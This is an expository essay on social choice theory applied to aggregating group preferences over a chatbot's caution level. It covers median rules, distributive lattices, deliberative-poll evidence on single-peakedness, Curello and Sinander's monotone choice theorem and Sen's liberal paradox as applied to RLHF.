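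When the number of people is odd, the middle person's ranking is the majority ranking. Suppose the middle person prefers x to y. If the people at both ends preferred y to x, opinion would switch twice along the line, and the ordering allows only one switch, so at least one end must agree with the middle. Everyone between that end and the middle then agrees too, and together they form a majority.

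Chloe can belong to a single-crossing group. Suppose she stands between Ana, whose ranking is abc, and a new member, Dan, whose ranking is cba. Only Dan prefers b to a, and only Ana prefers either a or b to c. Opinion therefore switches once on each pair as we move from Ana to Chloe to Dan, and the majority ranking is Chloe's, cab. The profile is not single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice. Single-peaked profiles can also fail to be single-crossing. The rankings of levels 1 to 4 by the three people are single-peaked, but no ordering of those people makes them single-crossing.

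### From a line to a lattice

When a chatbot policy combines several settings, the possible policies may not form a line. Suppose a group decides whether the chatbot should add a warning and whether it should withhold details about doses. There are four possible policies: neither, warning only, withholding only, and both. We can call one policy higher than another if it switches on everything the other does and more. Under this definition, neither "warning only" nor "withholding only" is higher than the other.

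These policies form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound (their join) and a greatest lower bound (their meet). The join of "warning only" and "withholding only" is "both", and their meet is "neither". The lattice is *distributive* because joins and meets combine as unions and intersections of sets do. A line is a special case in which the join of two levels is the higher one and the meet is the lower one.

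*Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2014) extends Moulin's theorem to this setting. An option lies between two others if it is no lower than their meet and no higher than their join. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one favourite and never ranks an option below both of the options it lies between. For such preferences, a rule in which each person votes for one option is strategy-proof exactly when it can be built by repeatedly taking medians of people's votes and fixed options. The median of three options is the join of their pairwise meets, which for yes-or-no settings is a majority vote on each setting. The theorem also holds under another common definition of single-peakedness, in which a person prefers any option between their favourite and a second option to that second option.

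Protection against groups does not carry over. On a line, a rule that is safe from individual liars is also safe from groups who coordinate their lies. Savaglio and Vannucci show that this can fail on a lattice, with an example about the requirements for a corporate post, here applied to the chatbot:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Equal last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warning only | Both | Neither, withholding only |
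| 2 | Withholding only | Both | Neither, warning only |
| 1 | Neither | Warning only | Withholding only, both |

If everyone votes honestly, each setting gets two of the five votes, so the chatbot does neither. Four of the five voters would rather it did both, and they can get that result by all voting for "both". None of them could gain by changing their vote alone.

Savaglio and Vannucci prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. On these four policies, no rule is safe from manipulation by groups if it treats all people alike, treats the two single-setting policies alike and can select any of the four. The same problem arises on any bounded distributive lattice with at least two options immediately above the lowest one.

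When there are three or more settings, the median can also select a policy that everyone likes less than another. Suppose each of three people objects strongly to a different setting and votes for the other two. Every setting gets two votes out of three, so the chatbot uses all of them, even if everyone would rather it used none. The median still selects any policy that everyone ranks top.

### How often real preferences fit a line

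The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public meets for a weekend to discuss an issue and question experts. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues with three to five options each. For each issue, they looked for the ordering of the options along a line that made the most people's rankings single-peaked, and recorded the share of people whose rankings fitted it before and after the discussion.

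| Public attention to the issue | Issues | Average share before | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Before discussion, then, no single line came close to fitting everyone. Even the 75% is not far above the guaranteed minimum, because those issues had only three options, and without ties some line then always fits at least two-thirds of people. The minimum falls to a third with four options and 13% with five.

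Across all thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of 10 points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue have a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. An experiment within that poll varied the order of topics. Most or all of the rise came while people were discussing revenue sharing, which suggests that the discussion caused it.

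After discussion, two randomly chosen participants were about 5 points less likely, on average, to have the same first choice. List and colleagues argue that discussion can still help people agree on what they are disagreeing about. In the ten cases where they could measure knowledge, the share whose rankings fit a single line rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less.

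There was still a Condorcet winner on every issue, before and after discussion, even where the best line fitted only 24% of people. Single-peakedness guarantees a winner, but a group can have one without it. The guarantee against misreporting is more easily lost, because people whose preferences do not fit the line may gain by lying, as Chloe did. List and colleagues chose each line after seeing the rankings, and the best line changed during discussion on eight of the thirteen issues. A company that asks people to choose a level of caution has to pick its line beforehand, and some people may think caution is the wrong way to describe the disagreement.

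Nobody seems to have tested whether people's rankings of chatbot answers are single-peaked. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) is the closest work, but it is theoretical. It shows that with at least three raters, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. One version of the result assumes that every ranking is equally likely, and another allows some answers to be more popular than others. Neither assumes that raters share a scale. If an odd number of raters had single-peaked preferences, the probability would be zero, so the result doesn't establish how often real raters produce cycles.

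Such a test would be hard to run on ordinary RLHF data, because each rater sees only a few answers. Researchers would need many people to rank the same answers, such as the five levels of caution, and could then count how many rankings fit the intended line.

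## A lattice result on choices that rise with a group's preferences

The median rule is safe from misreporting only if people's preferences fit a line. Curello and Sinander put no limits on preferences, but they ask for monotonicity rather than safety from misreporting. When the options form a closed and bounded set of numbers, their theorem guarantees a choice rule that respects unanimity and is monotone along the scale. The rule always gives an answer, even if the group includes people like Chloe, who puts the middle option last. The theorem depends on a precise definition of when one group is more cautious than another.

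### When one ranking is more cautious than another

Suppose a group chooses among levels 1, 2 and 3 only, so that 132, for example, is a ranking with level 2 last. One ranking *single-crossing dominates* another if it favours the higher level in every pair where the other ranking does. With ties, this means two things. Wherever the other ranking puts a higher level above or equal to a lower one, the dominating ranking must do so too, and wherever the other ranking puts the higher level strictly above, so must the dominating one. Without ties, a table is enough to make the comparison:

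| Ranking | Pairs in which it prefers the higher level |
|---|---|
| 123 | None |
| 213 | 2 over 1 |
| 132 | 3 over 2 |
| 231 | 2 over 1, 3 over 1 |
| 312 | 3 over 1, 3 over 2 |
| 321 | 2 over 1, 3 over 1, 3 over 2 |

One ranking dominates another if its row contains everything in the other's row. So 231 dominates 213, and 321 dominates every ranking. Neither 213 nor 132 dominates the other, because each prefers the higher level in a pair where the other prefers the lower one.

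Economists compare preferences in this way under many names. Curello and Sinander show that "more risk-averse than" and "more impatient than" are both special cases of single-crossing dominance. Dominance only compares two rankings, whereas the single-crossing condition of the last section, as Elkind and colleagues define it, limits which people can be in a group together.

The *join* of two rankings is the least cautious ranking that dominates both. Their *meet* is the most cautious ranking that both dominate. The join of 213 and 132 must rank level 2 above level 1 and level 3 above level 2, and only 321 in the table does both. By transitivity, the join ranks level 3 above level 1, although 213 and 132 both rank level 1 above level 3.

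Curello and Sinander prove that joins always work this way. The join of a set of rankings puts a higher level x above or equal to a lower level y exactly when we can go down from x to y in steps, where at each step at least one of the rankings puts the level we leave above or equal to the level we reach. If at least one of those preferences is strict, so is the join's. In the example, 132 puts 3 above 2 and 213 puts 2 above 1, so we can step down from 3 to 2 and then to 1. Meets work the same way with upward steps, so the meet of 231 and 312 is 123.

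When the options lie on a line, any two rankings have exactly one join and one meet, so the rankings form a lattice. The elements of this lattice are people's rankings, whereas in Savaglio and Vannucci's work they were the options themselves. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that rankings without ties form a lattice. Curello and Sinander allow ties and infinitely many options, and show that joins can fail to exist when the options do not form a line.

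### When one group is more cautious than another

To compare groups, we need to compare sets. One set of levels dominates another in the *strong set order* if, for every pair made of one level from each set, the higher level belongs to the dominating set and the lower belongs to the other. For example, {2, 3} dominates {1, 2}. But {1, 3} does not dominate {2}, because the higher of 1 and 2 is 2, which is not in {1, 3}. Sets can be ordered in other ways, but *Order-theoretical fixed point theorems for correspondences and application in game theory* (2024) notes that the usual definitions of a rising family of sets all agree when each set has only one element.

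The same definition works for sets of rankings if we replace "higher" and "lower" with the join and the meet. Group H is more cautious than group L if, for any ranking in L and any ranking in H, their join is in H and their meet is in L. As before, the comparison depends only on each group's support. For example, if L is {123, 213} and H is {231, 321}, then H dominates L. Each ranking in H dominates both rankings in L, so the join of any such pair is the ranking from H and the meet is the ranking from L.

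The comparison is demanding. Suppose one member of a group changes from 213 to 231 and the other from 132 to 312. Both have become more cautious, yet the new group does not dominate the old one, because the join of 213 and 312 is 321, which nobody in the new group holds. A rule can therefore be monotone along the scale and still lower its choice after every member has become more cautious. This makes the theorem easier to satisfy and its guarantee weaker than the name "monotone" suggests.

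### Why the consensus rises

The proof starts with a theorem about a single person's choices. If the person's new ranking dominates their old one, their set of best options rises in the strong set order. If their rankings have no ties, this means that their favourite never moves down. The economists Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon published the theorem in 1994, and Curello and Sinander also credit a 1992 paper by Marco LiCalzi and Arthur Veinott.

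To see why, let x be a best option under the old ranking and y a best option under the new one. If x is no higher than y, there is nothing to prove. If x is higher, the person liked x at least as much as y under the old ranking and still does, so x is also a best option under the new one. If they had strictly preferred x to y before, they would still do so, and y would not be a best option now. They were therefore indifferent, so y was also a best option under the old ranking. The higher option thus belongs to the new set and the lower one to the old set, as the strong set order requires.

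Curello and Sinander prove that if a group H dominates a group L, then H's consensus set dominates L's in the strong set order. This holds automatically if either set is empty. Otherwise, let x be in L's consensus set and y in H's. Again, only the case where x is higher than y needs proof.

The join of any L member's ranking with any H member's ranking belongs to H, so y is a best option for the join. The join also dominates the L member's ranking, for which x is a best option. By the Milgrom–Shannon theorem, the lower option, y, must then be a best option for that member too. This holds for every member of L, so y is in L's consensus set. The same argument with the meet shows that x is in H's consensus set.

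The comparison of groups is so strict because the proof requires every join to be in H and every meet to be in L. The proof doesn't require anyone's preferences to be single-peaked or depend on how many people hold each ranking.

### From consensus to a rule that always answers

A choice rule must return exactly one option, but a consensus set may contain several or none. Curello and Sinander begin with the groups that have a consensus. They need to pick one option from each group's consensus set so that a more cautious group never gets a lower option. A collection of picks that meets this condition is called a *monotone selection*.

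With finitely many options, we can always pick the lowest one in the consensus set. Suppose H dominates L. By the strong set order, the lower of the two groups' picks must be in L's consensus set. L's pick is the lowest option in that set, so H's pick must be at least as high. Kukushkin (2023), in *Maximizing a preference relation on complete chains and lattices*, uses the same method for a single person whose preferences change.

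With infinitely many options, a person's best options may have no lowest or highest one. Suppose the chatbot has a continuous dial from 1 to 5. Someone who likes 1 least and all other settings equally has no lowest best setting, because there is always a lower setting that is still above 1. Likewise, someone who likes 5 least and all other settings equally has no highest best setting. So the proof can't rely on always picking the lowest best option or always picking the highest.

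Kukushkin's 2023 paper includes an example in which no monotone selection exists. A parameter runs from 0 to 1. When it is 0, every number above 0 and up to 1 is a best choice. When it is above 0, the only best choice is the parameter's own value. Suppose we pick one half for parameter 0. At parameter one quarter we have to pick one quarter, so the choice falls as the parameter rises. The same happens with any other pick for parameter 0, because there is always a positive parameter smaller than that pick.

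These sets satisfy only half of the strong set order. If we take one number from each of two sets, the lower number always belongs to the set for the lower parameter, but the higher number need not belong to the set for the higher parameter. With finitely many options, that half would be enough, because picking the lowest option requires only that half. With infinitely many, both halves matter. Curello and Sinander find the picks using a theorem from Kukushkin's *Increasing selections from increasing multifunctions* (2013). According to the abstract of Kukushkin's *On the existence of monotone selections* (2009), it is sufficient that the sets rise in the strong set order and lie in a product of finitely many lines. This condition covers the case here, which has only one line.

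The rule must also choose for groups without a consensus. For each of these, Curello and Sinander take the infimum of the picks of all the groups that dominate it and have a consensus, meaning the greatest number that is no higher than any of those picks. Because the options form a closed and bounded set, the infimum is itself an option. Fewer of these groups dominate a more cautious group, and dropping picks cannot lower the infimum, so the rule is monotone along the scale. The proof also includes a default, the highest option, for groups that no group with a consensus dominates, but it never applies, because a group whose members all prefer more caution to less dominates every other group and agrees on the highest option.

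The published proof needs a small repair because it treats the strong set order as a partial order, which would require every group to dominate itself. A group dominates itself only if it contains the join and meet of any two of its rankings. Suppose a group has two members, one who ranks levels 1 and 2 equal first and level 3 last, and one who has the ranking 132. Their consensus set is {1}. The join of their rankings puts level 3 alone at the top, so the join is not in the group. Any group that dominates this one consists entirely of people whose only favourite is level 3. If the rule took the infimum over those groups alone, it would pick level 3, even though the members' consensus is level 1.

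Counting each group among the groups above itself, in addition to those that dominate it, repairs the proof. This replaces the strong set order with its reflexive closure. The infimum for a group with a consensus is then the group's own pick, and the rest of the proof still holds.

### One member against ninety-nine

Preference A (123) always ranks less caution higher, and the opposite preference, B (321), always ranks more caution higher. If a group contains only A and B, the only group above it with a consensus is {B}, where everyone agrees on level 3. The construction therefore picks level 3, B's favourite.

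Levels 1 and 2 for {A, B} would also satisfy the theorem. Apart from itself, {A, B} is comparable only with {A} and {B}, which must get levels 1 and 3. Any level chosen for {A, B} lies between these, so we can change that choice and leave the others as they are. The theorem therefore does not determine what to choose under the sharpest possible disagreement, and a designer who uses this construction has resolved it in favour of caution.

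Every rule that is monotone along the scale must make the same choice for a group with ninety-nine A's and one B as for a group with one A and ninety-nine B's. Both groups have the support {A, B}. The join of A and B is B, and their meet is A, so this set contains both the join and the meet and therefore dominates itself. Each group thus counts as at least as cautious as the other, so neither can get a lower choice.

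The median rule fails this test because the condition applies in both directions. The rule picks level 1 for the group with ninety-nine A's and level 3 for the group with ninety-nine B's. Most people would say the rise from 1 to 3 is right, since the group has become more cautious, but going from the ninety-nine B's to the ninety-nine A's, the median falls from 3 to 1.

This goes back to an earlier draft, *The preference lattice*, in which Curello and Sinander (2025) defined a choice rule as a function of the set of preferences alone, so the number of people holding each preference could not matter. They remarked that the distinction between sets and profiles was immaterial for their purposes. In the published version, the rule can use the whole profile, but numbers still cannot matter when the support dominates itself.

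Majorities can matter in other groups. The support {213, 132} does not contain its own join, so it does not dominate itself. The only groups comparable with it are {123} below and {321} above. A rule could therefore satisfy the condition and still pick level 2 when most members hold 213 and level 1 when most hold 132. A majority can count here but not in a group of A's and B's because of how the condition compares groups, and this difference has no obvious ethical basis.

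### A simpler rule for rankings without ties

The construction also handles the group {213, 132} poorly. The only group above it is {321}, whose members agree on level 3, so the construction picks level 3, even though both members of {213, 132} prefer level 1. The theorem permits this because the two members have different favourites, so respecting unanimity does not constrain the choice.

If there are finitely many options and nobody has ties, a much simpler rule avoids the problem by picking the highest of the members' favourites. Moulin's method gives this rule when all the fixed votes are at the top of the scale. The rule always picks somebody's favourite, so there is never another option that everybody prefers. If all members share a favourite, it picks that option.

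The rule is also monotone along the scale. Suppose H dominates L. The join of any ranking in H with the ranking in L that has the highest favourite is also in H. By the Milgrom–Shannon theorem, the join's favourite is at least as high as L's highest favourite, so H's highest favourite is too. Unlike the general condition, this rule also guarantees that the choice never falls if every member of a group becomes more cautious, because nobody's favourite then moves down.

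This shortcut doesn't prove the general theorem because it can fail when a member ranks levels equally. In the earlier group, one member ranked levels 1 and 2 tied for first and the other had the ranking 132. The highest level that anyone ranks first is 2, but the consensus is level 1.

Under this rule, if ninety-nine people want the chatbot to answer in full and one wants it to be as cautious as possible, the one person decides. A company might accept this if each ranking came from a different safety review and any of the reviews could reveal a serious danger, but it is much harder to justify in a public vote.

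### Why this does not contradict Muller and Satterthwaite

By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that respects unanimity and is Maskin monotone must be a dictatorship. But a dictatorship is not monotone along the scale. If the dictator holds ranking A and everyone else holds ranking B, the choice is level 1. If they swap rankings, the choice is level 3, although the support is still {A, B}. So for two or more people and three or more levels, no choice rule can respect unanimity and satisfy both kinds of monotonicity.

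The highest-favourite rule satisfies monotonicity along the scale but violates Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the members' rankings are 213 and 132, so the rule picks level 2. The second member's ranking then changes to 312. Level 2 is still last in that ranking, so no option has overtaken it, and Maskin monotonicity requires it to stay the winner. The rule picks level 3 instead. This does not violate monotonicity along the scale, because neither the original group nor the changed one dominates the other.

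The same example shows that the rule can reward lying. If the second member's true ranking is 132, reporting it honestly results in level 2, which they like least. Reporting 312 instead results in level 3, their second choice. Curello and Sinander's theorem doesn't guarantee that members will be honest, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it couldn't without restricting preferences. A designer who relies on Curello and Sinander's theorem therefore needs another reason to trust that the reported rankings are true, such as having taken them from models whose preferences can be measured directly.

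### What happens with a weaker consensus

Members of a large group seldom share a favourite, so a natural alternative is the set of options that everyone ranks first or second. Curello and Sinander call this set the *second consensus*. Formally, it contains every option to which each member strictly prefers at most one other.

If H dominates L and neither group has a full consensus, the second consensus also rises in the strong set order. For example, the group {123, 213} has no shared favourite, but both members put levels 1 and 2 in their top two. In the more cautious group {231, 321}, the second consensus contains levels 2 and 3.

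The result is less simple when there is a full consensus. Suppose a group has only the ranking 123, and someone with the ranking 132 joins. The new group dominates the old one, and level 1 remains everyone's favourite. But the second consensus shrinks from levels 1 and 2 to level 1 alone, which is not a rise in the strong set order. Curello and Sinander show that if the full consensus stays the same, the rest of the second consensus rises. Here the rest is level 2 before the change, and the result holds only because the rest is empty afterwards.

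One might expect the pattern to continue with everyone's top three, but it fails with four options. Curello and Sinander's example has two groups that share six rankings: 2134, 2314, 2341, 3214, 3241 and 3421. The groups differ in three others:

| Group | Other rankings | Options in everyone's top three |
|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 1234, 1324, 1342 | 3 |
| More cautious | 4213, 4231, 4321 | 2 |

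With four options, an option is in everyone's top three if nobody ranks it last. The shared rankings rule out levels 1 and 4. In the less cautious group, the ranking 1342 also rules out level 2, which leaves only level 3. In the more cautious group, nobody ranks level 2 last, but the ranking 4213 rules out level 3. As the group becomes more cautious, the option nobody ranks last drops from level 3 to level 2.

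With any number of options, the set that everyone ranks among their top k can fall as the group's preferences rise, whenever k is more than two and less than the total. With five levels of caution, this can happen for the top three and the top four. A company that picks a level nobody ranks last, which sounds like a reasonable compromise, could therefore make its chatbot less cautious when the group becomes more cautious.

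Sometimes a company has to exclude options, perhaps because a law forbids the chatbot from answering in full. Curello and Sinander's results for the consensus and second consensus still hold if the remaining levels have no gaps, as when only levels 2, 3 and 4 remain. For the full consensus, the proof works even with gaps, because one ranking still dominates another after we delete any set of options from both.

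### Several models of one person's preference

The same mathematics applies to uncertainty about a single user's preference. Suppose a developer wants to predict which level of caution the user would choose but has several candidate models of that preference. A model's prediction may also depend on the *menu*, the set of levels on offer. The developer wants to know the highest and lowest levels that any of the models predicts for each menu.

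The join dominates every candidate, so by the Milgrom–Shannon theorem its highest best option is at least as high as any candidate's. This gives an upper limit, and the meet similarly gives a lower limit. But these limits can be too wide. If the candidates are 213 and 132, their join is 321. On a menu of levels 1 and 3, the best option is level 3 under the join but level 1 under both candidates.

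No other single ranking gives the right upper limits for this pair either. The highest level that a candidate would choose is 2 from the menu {1, 2}, 3 from {2, 3} and 1 from {1, 3}. A ranking that matched all three would have to rank 3 at least as high as 2, 2 at least as high as 1, and 1 above 3, which is a cycle like the one that majority voting produced for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

Curello and Sinander identify the condition that excludes such cases. A set of candidates is *rich* if, whenever each option in a sequence is at least as good as the next according to some candidate (possibly a different one each time), at least one candidate ranks the first option at least as high as all the others in the sequence. The pair 213 and 132 fails with the sequence 3, 2, 1, because neither candidate ranks level 3 at least as high as both of the others. Adding the candidate 312 makes the set rich. A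 set is always rich if every option is some candidate's favourite, because the candidate whose favourite starts a sequence ranks it at least as high as all the others.

If the set of options is finite and the set of candidates is rich, the join and meet give exact limits for every menu. The join's choice is the highest that any candidate would make, and the meet's is the lowest. For example, the candidates 213, 132 and 312 have the join 321 and the meet 123. The developer can find the full range of choices from these two rankings alone, even though neither is a candidate.

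The two rankings also show how the range changes as the developer learns more about the user. If the old and new sets of candidates are both rich, the highest and lowest possible choices rise or stay the same on every menu exactly when the new join dominates the old join and the new meet dominates the old meet. Curello and Sinander also prove that richness is necessary, because if a set of candidates is not rich, we can arrange the options along a line so that no single ranking gives the correct upper limit for every menu.

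Their 2025 draft contains a result that does not require richness. It uses a weaker comparison of sets, the *alternative set order*. For any pair of elements, one from each set, the dominating set need only contain something at least as high as their join, and the other set something at least as low as their meet. For finite sets of numbers, this means that neither the maximum nor the minimum falls. If the set of candidates rises in this weaker sense and every candidate has a best option, the set of possible choices rises in the same sense.

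The possible choices need not rise in the strong set order, even if the candidates do. Suppose the candidates change from 123 and 213 to 132 and 321. The new set dominates the old one in the strong set order, but the possible choices change from levels 1 and 2 to levels 1 and 3. This is not a rise in the strong set order, because level 2 has dropped out while level 1 remains possible. A developer can therefore be sure that the range has not moved down, but cannot say that this particular user will choose a higher level than before.

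## More than one scale, and choices that need everyone's consent

Curello and Sinander's theorem needs options that lie on a single line. People who judge a chatbot's answers usually care about more than caution, though. They may also want an answer to be direct. Here are four replies to the question about stopping an antidepressant all at once:

| Label | Reply | Cautious | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
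| B | "Don't stop suddenly. Call your doctor first." | Yes | Yes |
| C | "There may be things to discuss with a doctor at some point." | Yes | No |
| D | "Yes, you can stop today." | No | Yes |
| N | "Some people stop and others carry on." | No | No |

Here, one reply is higher than another if it is at least as cautious and at least as direct, and more so on at least one of the two. B is higher than the other three replies, and N is lower than the other three. C and D are not comparable, because C is more cautious and D is more direct.

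### Chains, diamonds and crowns

Single-crossing dominance still makes sense here if we ignore incomparable pairs like C and D. But two rankings may no longer have a join (least upper bound).

Curello and Sinander use *chains* to find out when joins exist. These are the sequences of downward steps, each backed by at least one member, that determined joins on a line, but here each step must be between comparable options. If no chain connects two comparable options, every member prefers the lower one, so the least upper bound must also rank it above the higher one.

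Suppose Eva's ranking is CNDB and Finn's is NDBC. Their least upper bound would have to meet four demands:

| Demand | Reason |
|---|---|
| B above C | Finn prefers B |
| C above N | Eva prefers C |
| N above D | Both prefer N, so there is no chain from D to N |
| D above B | Both prefer D, so there is no chain from B to D |

The demands form a cycle, so no ranking meets them all. Eva's and Finn's rankings have upper bounds, such as BCND and DBCN, but neither of these lies below the other, and no upper bound lies below both.

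This is Curello and Sinander's example with new labels. They call the pattern behind it a *diamond*: one option at the top, one at the bottom, and two in between that are not comparable with each other. The other troublesome pattern is a *crown*. In the smallest crown, two upper options are each higher than two lower ones, but the upper two are not comparable with each other, and neither are the lower two. For example, if we score replies from 1 to 4 for caution and then for directness, the replies (4, 3), (3, 4), (2, 1) and (1, 2) form a crown. Larger crowns are closed zigzags in which each upper option is higher than its two neighbours and not comparable with anything else.

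Curello and Sinander prove that every pair of preferences has a least upper bound exactly when the order on the options contains no crown and no diamond. Under the same condition, larger sets of preferences also have least upper bounds. The examples show that the condition is necessary. To prove that it is sufficient, Curello and Sinander show that without diamonds, the demands on any three mutually comparable options are consistent, and that without crowns, any longer cycle of demands has a shortcut that reduces it to shorter cycles. A theorem by the economist Kotaro Suzumura then guarantees that the demands can be extended to a complete ranking.

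A set of three options cannot contain either pattern. Two independent scales always contain a diamond, made of the four combinations of a low and a high value on each scale. Any lattice that is not a line also contains one, because it has two incomparable options, and these form a diamond with their join and meet.

### What this leaves open

With two scales, some of the joins needed to compare groups do not exist, so the proof that the consensus rises fails at its first step. A good rule for two scales may still exist.

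However, the aim has to change, because a dominating ranking can't always produce a choice at least as high. Suppose one person ranks the options CDBN and another ranks them DCBN. They disagree only about C and D, which are not comparable, so each ranking dominates the other. A rule that respects unanimity must pick C for the first person alone and D for the second alone. C and D would then each have to be at least as high as the other, which is impossible for options that aren't comparable.

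A more modest aim is that a higher group never chooses an option below the lower group's choice. Suppose nobody has ties, and call one group higher than another only if each of its members' rankings dominates every ranking in the other group. Any rule that always picks some member's favourite then achieves the aim. If the lower group chooses x, one of its members prefers x to everything below it. Everyone in the higher group must share those preferences, so none of them has a favourite below x. Plurality voting with a fixed tie-breaking rule is one such rule, and it also respects unanimity. The guarantee is weak because few real groups meet this condition, but it shows that missing joins do not rule out every sensible rule.

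### Sen's theorem about rights

In the cycle for Eva and Finn, two of the demands come from one person's preference and two from a preference they share. Sen (1970) proved a theorem about individual rights with the same structure in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He considered the complaint that majority voting is illiberal because it lets other people decide private matters, such as the colour of someone's walls. A person *decides* a pair of options if the group must always follow that person's preference between them. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each decide at least one pair. He proved that no rule can accept every profile, satisfy minimal liberalism, follow every unanimous preference and always leave a best option to choose.

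His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. The three possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) describes their preferences. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude forced to read it.

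| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

A liberal would let Prude decide between Prude reading and nobody reading, and Prude prefers that nobody reads. A liberal would also let Lewd decide between Lewd reading and nobody reading, and Lewd prefers to read. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. So nobody reading beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading. Whatever the group chooses, it violates either somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

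The two pairs need not share an option. Suppose one person decides between x and y and ranks the options wxyz, while another decides between z and w and ranks them yzwx. Their rights put x above y and z above w. Both people prefer w to x and y to z, which completes a cycle. Curello and Sinander use the same two rankings to show that preferences can lack a least upper bound when the options form a crown.

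Sen's theorem requires neither Arrow's independence condition nor fully transitive group preferences. Avoiding the conflict requires giving up some rights, overriding some unanimous preferences or excluding some preference profiles.

### Mishra's argument from rights

In 2023, Mishra applied Sen's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no model trained through a democratic process can respect every user's private preferences. One such preference might be a student's wish not to see language they consider racist when using a chatbot in class. Mishra recommended that developers align models narrowly with particular groups or tasks.

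Mishra's example does not produce the conflict in Sen's theorem, though the theorem itself still holds. In the example, a model can say that a political party is fascist (reply 1), that it is not (reply 2), or that the matter is complicated (reply 3). From best to worst, one rater ranks the replies 312 and the other ranks them 231. According to Mishra, respecting the raters' rights requires ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The collective ranking 231 does both. It also respects unanimity, because the only preference the raters share is for 3 over 1. To get Sen's cycle, the second rater would need the ranking 123, but that rater is supposed to reject the claim that the party is fascist, so they would hardly rank reply 1 first.

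The theorem may not apply to RLHF at all. Sen's rights concern matters private to one person, whereas a reply that a chatbot gives to everyone is not private to any rater. How the chatbot talks to one particular user is closer to a private matter, but a company could let each user decide that. Sen's conflict would then arise only if users also had strong preferences about what the chatbot told other people. Some surely do, for example about medical or political misinformation.

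Mishra also claims that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but the theorem doesn't establish this. As *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) explains, Sen proved that in some possible situations a rule must violate either rights or unanimity. His proof doesn't show how many such situations there are or how many people lose out in them.

### Replies to Sen

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected to Sen's definition of liberalism, arguing that there is no general presumption in favour of individual freedom when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that their version of liberalism would protect a person's freedom only when nobody objected. It would then demand nothing beyond unanimity, and he called it an "empty box". His reply seems correct, since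 people rarely need a right to do what everyone else is happy for them to do.

Allan Gibbard kept the rights but allowed people to waive them. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these alienable rights and notes that they are consistent with unanimity. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd can exercise his own right and read it, which is the worst outcome for Prude. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading the book himself. Lewd has no such reason to waive his right, but Prude's waiver is enough to remove the cycle.

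The solution assumes that Prude keeps his word. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so someone would have to make him read it. A liberal may find that no better than the original violation of Prude's right. Waivers are easier to accept for a chatbot's settings, where a user might agree to a shared policy in return for others doing the same and the company can enforce the agreement automatically.

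The philosopher Robert Nozick instead denied that rights belong in a ranking of outcomes, writing in 1974 that they "do not determine a social ordering" (quoted in Mezzetti). People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then chooses among the remaining outcomes. In Sen's example, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, which leaves the group nothing to choose. Both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. Nozick therefore avoids the contradiction by letting rights override unanimity.

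Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework cannot represent rights of this kind, but also that Nozick's solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can conflict with unanimity even when the formal description of those rights includes people's different understandings of the same events.

Nozick's approach is the easiest for a company to put into practice. Users could control the settings that affect only them, and the group would vote on the rest.

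### Requiring consent

Some policies have to be the same for everyone, so the group cannot divide them into private matters. Curello and Sinander give the example of state surveillance, where Sen's condition would make at least two individuals dictators over some aspect of the policy. A 2020 version of their paper has a section describing a different kind of protection, which is not in the published version. Certain options are protected against certain others, meaning the group may rank one of those others above the protected option only if every member consents.

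Curello and Sinander impose two conditions on a ranking rule:

- If x is protected against y and at least one member prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree, unless a chain of objections forces the opposite order.

The exception in the second condition is necessary even when the options lie on one line. If each level of caution is protected against every lower level, two members with the rankings 213 and 132 force level 3 above level 1, although both prefer level 1. The join of those rankings also placed level 3 above level 1.

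Curello and Sinander call a rule that meets both conditions *acceptable*. Such a rule must always return a least upper bound of the members' rankings, so the protections cannot contain a crown or a diamond. A company that protects both caution and directness therefore has no acceptable rule if all four combinations are possible.

Avoiding those two patterns is not enough, however. Curello and Sinander prove that an acceptable rule exists exactly when the protections form one of two shapes:

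- A *fork* is a line of options, each protected against all those further down, except that one end of the line may split into several options with no protection against each other.
- A *shattered fork* has one option that is protected against several others, or several options that are protected against one. The several options have no protection against each other, and any remaining options are outside the protections altogether.

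With three options or fewer, the protections always have one of these shapes. With four, they can easily fail to.

Protecting the status quo is one constraint that passes. Suppose a chatbot already uses one of several existing replies. The group may rank another existing reply above it only if everyone agrees, but all other comparisons are free, including those with newly written replies. This constraint is a shattered fork. It works because the demands on the collective ranking can't form a cycle. Every objection favours the current reply, so a cycle that passes through each reply once could contain only one objection, and all its other steps would be unanimous preferences. Together, those preferences would imply that everyone prefers some other existing reply to the current one, which contradicts the objection to that reply.

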